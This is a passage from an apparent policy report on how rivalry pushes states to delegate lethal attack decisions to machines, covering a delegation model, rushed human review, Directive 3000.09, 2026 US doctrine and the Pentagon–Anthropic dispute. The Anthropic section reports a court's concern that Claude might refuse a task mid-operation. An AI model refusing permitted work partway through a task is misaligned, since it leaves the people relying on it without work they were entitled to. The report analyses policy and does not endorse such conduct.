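The model leaves out that states can choose different degrees of delegation for different weapons, and that they choose repeatedly. Repetition should discourage delegation, because a state can punish a rival that delegates by delegating later itself. Dasdan notes, however, that this works reliably only when the players are patient and can see what the others did, and a hidden software setting is very hard to see. The model also leaves out the harm that one state's accidents do to the other. Including this harm would not change either state's choice, since a state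 suffers from its rival's accidents whether or not it delegates, but it would make the outcome worse when both delegate.

Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *c* for a real weapon, and they must differ from one weapon to the next. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, a slow reaction can lose the ship, and there are few civilians to hit by mistake. For a robot searching houses, the harm from accidents could easily outweigh any gain in speed.

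### How talk of a race changes the odds

In the trust version of the model, a state's beliefs about its rival can decide the outcome. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that talk of a race can create the security dilemma it is meant to describe, because each side takes the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent.

In a January 2026 memorandum that rivals can read, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He also told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system doesn't quite do what people intend.

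Suppose a Chinese planner puts the chance of American delegation at 40 percent, then raises it to 60 percent after reading this. With *a* = 1, *b* = 5 and *c* = 3, China's best choice changes from keeping human approval to delegating, even though no American weapon has changed. Exaggerating how much the slower side would lose has a similar effect. If the planner believes *b* is 9, the threshold for delegating falls from 50 percent to 25 percent.

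The memorandum is weaker evidence about weapons than these phrases suggest. Much of it concerns office software, data sharing and planning tools, and it contains no order to remove human approval from attacks. A Chinese planner might also discount it as a message meant for slow-moving American officials. But the planner can't be certain of that, and it would be dangerous to be too optimistic.

### Forty targets in five minutes

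Time pressure can reduce human control even in a state that never decides to delegate attack decisions to machines. In an invented example, software finds 40 targets that a commander wants to attack within 300 seconds, and a proper review takes 30 seconds per target. Reviewing them all properly takes 1,200 seconds of work, so the unit needs four operators. A single operator who had to get through the whole list would have 7.5 seconds per target.

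With 30 seconds, an operator might watch the video, check the position against a list of protected sites and look for people nearby, but with 7.5 seconds the operator can only glance at the picture and read the software's label. That leaves the operator knowing nothing the software doesn't, with little basis for disagreeing with it. Refusing is also harder than approving, because a commander may ask why a target got away but is less likely to ask about one the operator approved along with the rest. A human still approves all 40 attacks, but only as a formality.

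The operator could insist on spending the full 30 seconds on each target and review only ten. The other 30 escape if a human is in the loop, and the commander can count exactly how many targets were lost to careful review. If the human is on the loop instead, the software attacks those 30 without review.

A faster rival leaves operators less time to review each target, even if no one changes a rule. If the enemy becomes able to move its missile launchers after 150 seconds, the same unit needs eight operators, or its single operator has 3.75 seconds per target. Training more operators takes months, but switching the software from waiting for approval to waiting for an objection may take minutes. Critics raised the problem at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

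Armies are pressed to give up careful review when many targets appear together and will soon be gone, and when they employ only enough operators for an average hour. The average number of targets alone does not force a large army to do so. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 figure that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that scans drone video, flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 100 hours, a week's work for three people. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 25 people, whom a large army can surely spare.

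Delays in an attack can also come from the chain of command rather than from human review itself. In Afghanistan, American pilots waited up to an hour for their chain of command to give them permission to fire. Letting a more junior officer decide could have saved most of that hour while still leaving the decision to a person.

Scharre worries about this spreading beyond single units. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. Automated trading is a small-scale precedent, having contributed to "flash crashes" in which prices lurch before anyone can step in. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt two armies, so their forces might escalate a clash before political leaders hear about it.

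### Cutting corners on tests

Rivalry can also weaken control before a weapon reaches the field. Operators can control a weapon only if they can predict what it will do, and that takes testing. In his memorandum, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he has also said such barriers now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

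Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* is only partly fair in objecting that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, but he also asked for measures of how AI affects missions, and an unreliable system should do badly on those. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons also still requires tests under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

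Militaries can rush safety testing even without pressure from a rival. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, a US tiltrotor aircraft, killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, its managers had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre's use of the case does show the danger of haste, but the haste came from the US budget process.

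### Fewer soldiers and cheaper drones

States can have other reasons besides fear of a rival to take people out of attacks, such as a shortage of soldiers, as in South Korea, and these reasons can combine with that fear. Kempkey and colleagues expect a similar pressure in long wars that wear down a state's institutions, where AI may replace people in intelligence work and decision-making. The army in the example above might keep one operator instead of four because it has nobody else.

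In the model, the staff a state saves by delegating offset some of its losses from accidents. If those savings are worth 1, the net loss from delegating falls from 3 to 2 and the threshold falls from one half to one quarter. If they are worth 2, the threshold is zero, and the slightest suspicion of the rival is enough to make the state delegate.

Cheap drones add to the pressure to reduce human control. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 RAND assessment that large numbers of uncrewed systems may become better value as they get cheaper and more capable, though RAND expects sophisticated weapons to keep a role. Small attack drones in Ukraine take three to six people each to operate, so an army that wanted a thousand in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. When drones are cheap and pilots take months to train, the shortage of pilots gives an army a strong reason to let one person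 launch many drones, even though that person can't supervise each one closely.

Near the start of the Pentagon's Replicator programme, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme might speed up decisions about how much control to leave to machines.

### Companies and budgets

Companies that sell military AI gain when governments fear falling behind. In *Agentic Warfare*, the American company Scale AI warns that China's military is already moving towards human-machine teams and that the United States risks entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset". The warning may be right, but Scale AI has a commercial interest in the military AI it recommends. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a growing coalition of arms makers and AI companies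 behind military AI.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders". In 2021 it warned about China's progress and urged a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. But commercial interest can't explain everything it recommended, because its report also devoted a chapter to the risks of autonomous weapons and AI in war, and called for much better testing.

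Money also creates incentives inside the armed forces. Hegseth ordered a budget review of exercises and experiments that do not make meaningful use of AI and autonomy. This gives officers planning exercises a reason to include autonomous systems, regardless of what China is doing or whether the systems help.

### Lessons from smaller wars

Most research on AI and catastrophic war focuses on the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that smaller wars deserve more attention, partly because armies test new weapons in them and rivals then feel they have to match those weapons. They count the war in Ukraine as a smaller war because only one side is a great power.

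The lessons spread through allies as well as observers. Russia has tested Iranian Shahed designs in Ukraine, and what it learned has shaped drones that the Houthis and Hezbollah later received. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory, where they could learn to build the drones themselves. Practices may spread along with equipment. If armies use autonomous weapons in a smaller war without being punished, other governments may come to see such weapons as normal.

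Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, and think the effect may be modest. The war in Ukraine may even reduce tension between states, because cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks extremely expensive, and states have less to fear from each other when attacking is hard.

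Planners can also draw the wrong lesson from Ukraine, where drones finish attacks without their pilots mainly because of jamming. Jamming is a good reason to give drones in the Taiwan Strait the same ability, but it does not by itself justify letting software choose the targets there.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that competition in military AI was not an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast under pressure from each other. Military spending normally grows about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent and sometimes 20 to 25. American military AI research cost about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the defence budget. AI spending would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a year to raise the whole budget by 10 percent.

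That figure is now old. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition". The Pentagon's 2027 request for drones and defences against them is about 5 percent of its $1.5 trillion budget proposal. The request covers much more than AI, and Congress has not approved most of it, but military robots are now a large enough part of the Pentagon's plans to matter. Wallace's test also requires abnormal growth in a rival's spending, and China's figures are too uncertain to show whether this is happening there.

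Others object to the word "race". Arbel and Tokson point out that there is no finish line and AI methods leak so quickly that a leader's progress often helps its competitors catch up. They concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft, where factories and hard-won manufacturing skill matter more than published ideas. Uncrewed jets probably fall between these two cases. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that the leading AI companies do not build weapons, and that there are enough statistics to choose from to support almost any claim about who is ahead.

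The idea of an arms race may be especially harmful for countries such as Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge argues that this idea makes AI policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing, when such countries need to think about their own economic security.

Scharre doubts that the competition is an arms race and thinks "security dilemma" describes it better, but he has never dismissed the danger. He allows that there could be an arms race in speed, in which each side gets faster without gaining ground, much as predators and prey evolve to outrun each other. The spending test would not detect such a race. An army can move from human approval to human supervision by changing a setting on weapons it already owns, so two states could give up a great deal of human control without increasing their budgets.

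### Why commanders might refuse

The best argument against this is that soldiers don't want weapons they can't trust. A commander answers for what a weapon does, and one that fires on friendly troops kills soldiers and may leave others unwilling to use it again. Speed helps little if the faster decision is wrong, so *a* and *b* may be much smaller than enthusiasts suppose. If accidents do more harm than being slow, so that *c* exceeds both *a* and *b*, a state should keep human approval even when it is certain its rival has given up its own.

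War could strengthen this caution. Kempkey and colleagues, who set out the case for hasty deployment, accept that armies may prefer slower and more reliable systems when an error could cause military or political disaster. Safety may also reduce speed less than people assume, in which case commanders would not have to choose between them.

All the known owners of the Super aEgis II sentry gun kept a person in the loop. An American captain put off an AI update while facing Houthi missiles, when the pressure to react quickly was extremely high.

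But militaries tolerate many accidents. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the armed forces. Commanders may accept a fairly dangerous weapon if it helps them win, particularly if the people at risk are on the other side.

Rivalry alone doesn't determine how careful a military is. Its own institutions matter too, and an admiral who insists on testing can resist a good deal of pressure. American and Soviet submarine crews competed closely for decades, yet strict procedures have kept the American fleet's accident rate extremely low, while the Soviet and Russian fleet's has been much higher.

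States may also adopt autonomous weapons for reasons that have little to do with how much control their rivals give to machines. Phalanx fires by itself because incoming missiles are too fast for a human operator, and it would need to do so even if a person had aimed every missile. South Korea has a shortage of conscripts. An army whose drones lose contact with their operators because of jamming may make them autonomous, but it is then responding to the jamming and not to the enemy's autonomous weapons. Each of these reasons could lead a state to build the same autonomous weapons that the security dilemma predicts.

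### Telling the explanations apart

Officials' public statements are poor evidence of their motives. The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason American forces may need fully autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This fits the security dilemma well, but a military that mainly wanted money or had too few operators would also mention its rivals.

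The timing of rule changes would be more informative. If fear of a rival drives delegation, a state should loosen its approval rules soon after learning that the rival has loosened its own, even if its staffing and the jamming it faces haven't changed. It should also be willing to tighten them again if it gets convincing evidence that the rival has tightened its own. A state that delegates to save staff would have no reason to tighten its rules in response.

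If armies are reducing human control because of jamming, they can be expected to keep a person in charge of any drone whose control link still works. Pilots would steer drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, until the end of the attack, while radio-controlled drones in the same unit would finish attacks alone. If armies also removed people from control of the cable drones, jamming could not explain that change.

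Comparing states would also help show whether rivalry leads them to reduce human control. Hamas and Hezbollah have not fielded autonomous weapons that could outpace Israel's, so if Israel delegates as many decisions to machines as the United States does, fear of faster enemy weapons is unlikely to be its main reason. If companies and budgets influence these decisions, militaries should buy systems that units rarely use, and warnings about rivals should intensify before spending votes without new intelligence to support them.

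The strongest evidence that commanders insist on reliability would be a state that restored human approval after a serious accident while its rival kept delegating. A state that fielded a weapon it knew was faulty, because it feared falling behind, would be strong evidence for the opposite view.

Armies could test fairly easily whether approval has become a formality. Their software can record how long operators spend on each target and how many they reject. A low rejection rate alone would prove little, since the software might be accurate. But trainers could add known false targets to an exercise and count how many operators catch with 30 seconds per target and with 7.5 seconds. If they catch most with the longer time and almost none with the shorter, operators who are rushed are in effect approving whatever the software selects.

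## What each state's rules require of a human, and how they have changed

None of the seven states appears to have published a rule that a person must approve every attack. The United States has the most detailed public rules, in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive dates from 2012, and the latest public version is from January 2023. It is an internal order, not a law, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

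### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It would probably not cover an FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way into a truck, but adding terminal guidance would bring that drone under the rules.

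Officials then classify the weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on whether the weapon or an operator selects its targets. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select individual targets or "specific target groups". A particular formation of tanks can be such a group, but a model of tank cannot. A commander who orders drones to destroy any T-72 they find has not selected a target in the directive's sense, so those drones are autonomous weapons.

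A weapon's category can also depend on how crews use it. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews fire it in a way that makes its seeker likely to detect only the selected target. It might not qualify if they fire it into a crowded harbour.

Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of a single weapon. The judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it does not require manual control. If a commander sends 20 drones to attack landing craft in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for half an hour, the commander has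 judged the place, the time and the kind of target, which could be enough even though nobody approves each strike. The same order might not meet the requirement over a busy port.

A flexible standard makes sense for a policy that has to cover both a ship's gun and a robot searching houses, but it also means outsiders can rarely show that someone has broken it.

A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to stop. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

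### The senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

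Before development, the three check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. Engineers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

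Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, though not from ordinary testing and legal checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are supposed to act autonomously;
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects;
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
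- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers.

The table applies these tests to weapons described earlier, as if American forces wanted to introduce them today. The Pentagon has not confirmed these classifications.

| Weapon and use | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Fury, firing only when an operator orders an attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx, defending a crewed ship under supervision | Autonomous, supervised | No |
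| Altius, with a mode in which the operator only supervises | Autonomous, supervised | Yes |
| Harpy, searching an area for radars | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sentry gun, firing at people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. An update that let a lock-on drone search for its own targets would also require a review, because the drone would become an autonomous weapon. The armed service that wants the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, and a working group of officials from across the department advises on borderline cases when a service asks. A service in a hurry could therefore decide that an update changes too little to need a review.

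The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A law passed for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

The directive does not ban any class of weapon, even weapons that attack people without human supervision. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Reviewers can reject an individual weapon, but the public cannot tell whether they ever have. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular system. Congress knows more, because the Pentagon must send its defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons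 until the end of 2029.

The directive does not prohibit the offensive use of fully autonomous weapons once the officials have signed. Just Security interprets it to mean that the US military does not currently authorise such use. That may well be true in practice, since there are no reports of it.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", and the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged. The revision kept the basic standard of human judgement and the double review but changed several details, not all in the same direction.

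The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that they would not start choosing targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 text no longer contains that sentence. The legal difference is small, because a drone that started choosing targets after losing contact would still count as an autonomous weapon and need senior approval, and the same officials could also have approved an exception under the 2012 rules. But designers now have to work out from the definitions what the 2012 text stated plainly about lost contact, which jamming causes every day in Ukraine.

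The exemptions widened between 2012 and 2023. The 2012 version covered weapons that defend crewed bases and onboard weapons that defend crewed vehicles. The 2023 version added weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it allows a weapon in one place to defend a ship or base somewhere else. The 2012 text also barred exempt defensive systems from selecting people as targets. The 2023 text limits their targets to "materiel", meaning equipment, which has much the same effect.

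The waiver also became broader in 2023, when the directive dropped a 2012 exception that kept the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review. Another part of the directive and a separate policy on the law of war still require legal reviews. In the 2012 version, testing was meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, whereas in the 2023 version it is meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is weaker but more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat.

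Other changes made the rules stricter. The older directive limited the time a weapon could take over an attack, and the 2023 version also limits the area. It added the check on risks to non-targets, the requirement for quick reprogramming and a duty to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in places, but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

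### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces decide what to attack, to replace the September 2024 edition. It did not announce the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or in this report's terms, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

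The doctrine's forecast that full autonomy may become necessary does not authorize it. Doctrine guides commanders but does not replace Directive 3000.09, so an autonomous weapon would still need the approvals the directive requires. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but supplies none. Still, officers write plans and equipment requests with doctrine in mind, so the forecast can help bring about full autonomy.

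A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But Phalanx selects and attacks targets by itself in automatic mode. The statement can be accurate only if the official did not count Phalanx as AI or shooting down a missile as a critical decision.

### The June memorandum and the missing directive

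On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews to keep it current with advances in AI.

The memorandum contains little about what the new directive should require. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests a faster review. But it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its communications link, so a strict reading of the definition would be hard to reconcile with a weapon that searches for targets under jamming. Officials could argue, however, that setting limits before launch is enough control.

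Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the hurry in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He added that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. The Pentagon therefore has both military and moral reasons to test these weapons carefully.

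The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. There appears to be no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new directive by early December. The January 2023 text remains the latest known version, and nobody outside the government can say whether its successor will be looser. The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. But the law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why, so an unannounced revision would probably not stay secret for long.

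The Pentagon sped up reviews of defences against drones in an autumn 2026 memorandum, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum generally allows ten days for a legal review once reviewers have the information they need. Officials who reject a request to use such a defence must give written reasons. The armed services may reuse one another's safety reviews if the system and its use are the same. Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible, and the memorandum does not remove the human decision from an attack, but it makes it harder for a cautious official to reject a request than to approve one.

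### What Congress might require

Congress could put the rules into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer loosen them by itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the rules closely follow a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

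The draft would keep the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and write the existing senior review into law. It would also make the standard more concrete by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

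The duty to allow supervision could be the largest change since 2012. The present directive lets officials approve a weapon with the human out of the loop, whereas the Senate text, read strictly, would require at least a human on the loop. It is unclear how this would apply to a drone that loses its link halfway to a target. The committee does not seem to want a ban, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's testing office would have to enforce the new testing standards, but the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

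The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive to address many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department. The House passed its bill in July by 216 to 212. The Senate failed to open debate on its own bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The idea would probably survive, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee once the Democrats take over.

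### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic also tried to limit autonomous weapons through its terms of use. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three competitors. Two months later, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make its model, Claude, available for all lawful uses. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require the same of every AI supplier.

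According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical for national defence, but he considered today's leading AI models "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), its concern reportedly grew after Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude.

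On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. He made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts have disagreed.

In California, District Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled for the company in August. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she found unlawful retaliation. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply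 chain risk* quotes her ruling.

In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task in the middle of an operation, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law was meant to address.

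Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but other federal agencies may use it.

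None of these rulings decides whether autonomous weapons are lawful or how much human control they need. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon. If Amodei was right about reliability, such a weapon should already fail the tests in Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's restriction would matter most if officials waived the directive's review or a new directive weakened it. The Pentagon fairly argues that a company's terms of use are a poor substitute for public rules, but it was preparing to rewrite those rules when it made the argument.

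### Britain and Germany

British policy uses a test much like the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement from June 2022, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can be involved by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting limits beforehand, so a British drone could choose its own targets within those limits.

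Earlier doctrine, since withdrawn by the ministry, described an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's broader intent. No weapon could do that, so Britain could promise not to develop autonomous weapons while using Phalanx. The 2022 test that replaced this position applies to weapons that exist, but it does not include the old promise. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined.

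JSP 936, a further set of rules from 2024, makes named senior officers in each part of the armed forces responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. The Financial Times has since reported that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. The 2022 wording does not rule this out, so allowing it might change practice more than policy.

German governments have stated their position mainly in coalition agreements. In 2018 the governing parties rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control. The next coalition, in 2021, rejected lethal autonomous weapons *completely* beyond human control. The word "completely" narrows the commitment considerably. If a commander chooses the area and time of an attack, a weapon is arguably not completely beyond human control, even if its software picks every target. The 2021 coalition has since lost office, but German diplomats have kept broadly the same position.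 Coalition agreements do not bind the armed forces as a law would. The European Union's AI Act binds Germany, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### China, Russia, Israel and South Korea

China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is so narrow that hardly any real weapon would meet it. China listed five characteristics in papers submitted to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022. To meet the definition, a weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

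A weapon seems to need all five features to count as unacceptable. Russia's V2U, at least in the versions without a radio, may meet the first three. But it looks for certain kinds of target, so its makers could deny that it is indiscriminate, and there is no evidence that it learns during a mission. China could build a similar drone without breaking its stated policy. It could also build a weapon that chose all its own targets, as long as the weapon had a stop button. However, the 2022 paper also says that acceptable weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time, which is stricter than the list. China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear what its officers must do in practice.

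Russia accepts in principle that people must remain responsible for autonomous weapons and keep control of them, and its defence ministry said so in a concept for military AI published in 2022. But Russia insists that each state may choose its own form of control, which can consist of limits on a weapon's targets, area or operating time. The principle therefore excludes very little, because a commander who sends a V2U drone to a stretch of front has arguably set such limits.

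Israel has not published a directive on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats speak of appropriate human judgement, as the Americans do, and hold that people exercise it at several stages, from designing a weapon to deciding where to launch it. On this view, operators of the Harpy drone control it when they choose its search area, even though the drone itself picks which radars to attack. Military lawyers review new weapons, but their conclusions are not public.

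South Korea told a UN meeting in 2015 that it was wary of fully autonomous weapons that remove meaningful human control, because they might malfunction and leave nobody accountable. This wording is closer to that of campaigners than to the Pentagon's. But it was a diplomatic statement, and it did not stop South Korean companies from building a sentry gun with an automatic mode. The country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used solely for defence.

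### The seven compared

The strongest legal duty on most of these states comes from Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires members to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Britain, Germany, China, Russia and South Korea have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, although both carry out legal reviews. The duty is limited because each state does its own checking, need not publish the result, and can approve a weapon that can fire without human authorization.

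| State | Must a person approve each attack? | Who reviews weapons? | Is the policy binding? | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Three senior officials, with exemptions | Yes, inside the Pentagon, but waivable | Mixed in 2023; doctrine looser in 2026; new directive awaited |
| United Kingdom | No | Defence ministry lawyers and senior officers | Yes, inside the ministry | Clearer test since 2022, without the old promise |
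| Germany | No | Defence ministry | Political commitment | Slightly looser wording in 2021 |
| China | No such public rule | Not disclosed | Diplomatic statement | No clear change since 2018 |
| Russia | No | Not disclosed | Ministry concept | No clear change |
| Israel | No such public rule | Military lawyers | No public policy document | Unknown |
| South Korea | No such public rule | Defence ministry | Diplomatic statement | Unknown |

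The American rules look the most permissive partly because so much of them is public. Outsiders can see the exemptions and waivers in them, but cannot know whether Chinese or Israeli rules are stricter or barely exist.

### Which changes cite rivals

If fear of rivals is driving states to give up human control, they should at least sometimes mention rivals when they change their rules. The clearest example is the April doctrine, which cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason why complete autonomy may become necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials had earlier said that the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did.

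In NSPM-11, Trump also complains that competitors have used AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while American bureaucracy slowed adoption. The memorandum gives no evidence for this. The wreckage of Russia's V2U supports the complaint, but the Pentagon found in 2025 that Chinese systems advertised with AI features still depended heavily on their operators.

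It is harder to tell whether competition with other states drove the 2023 revision. The Pentagon attributed the revision to changes in technology, in its own organisation and in the "security environment". That last phrase could refer to China and Russia, but the announcement did not name them, and the revision tightened some rules while loosening others.

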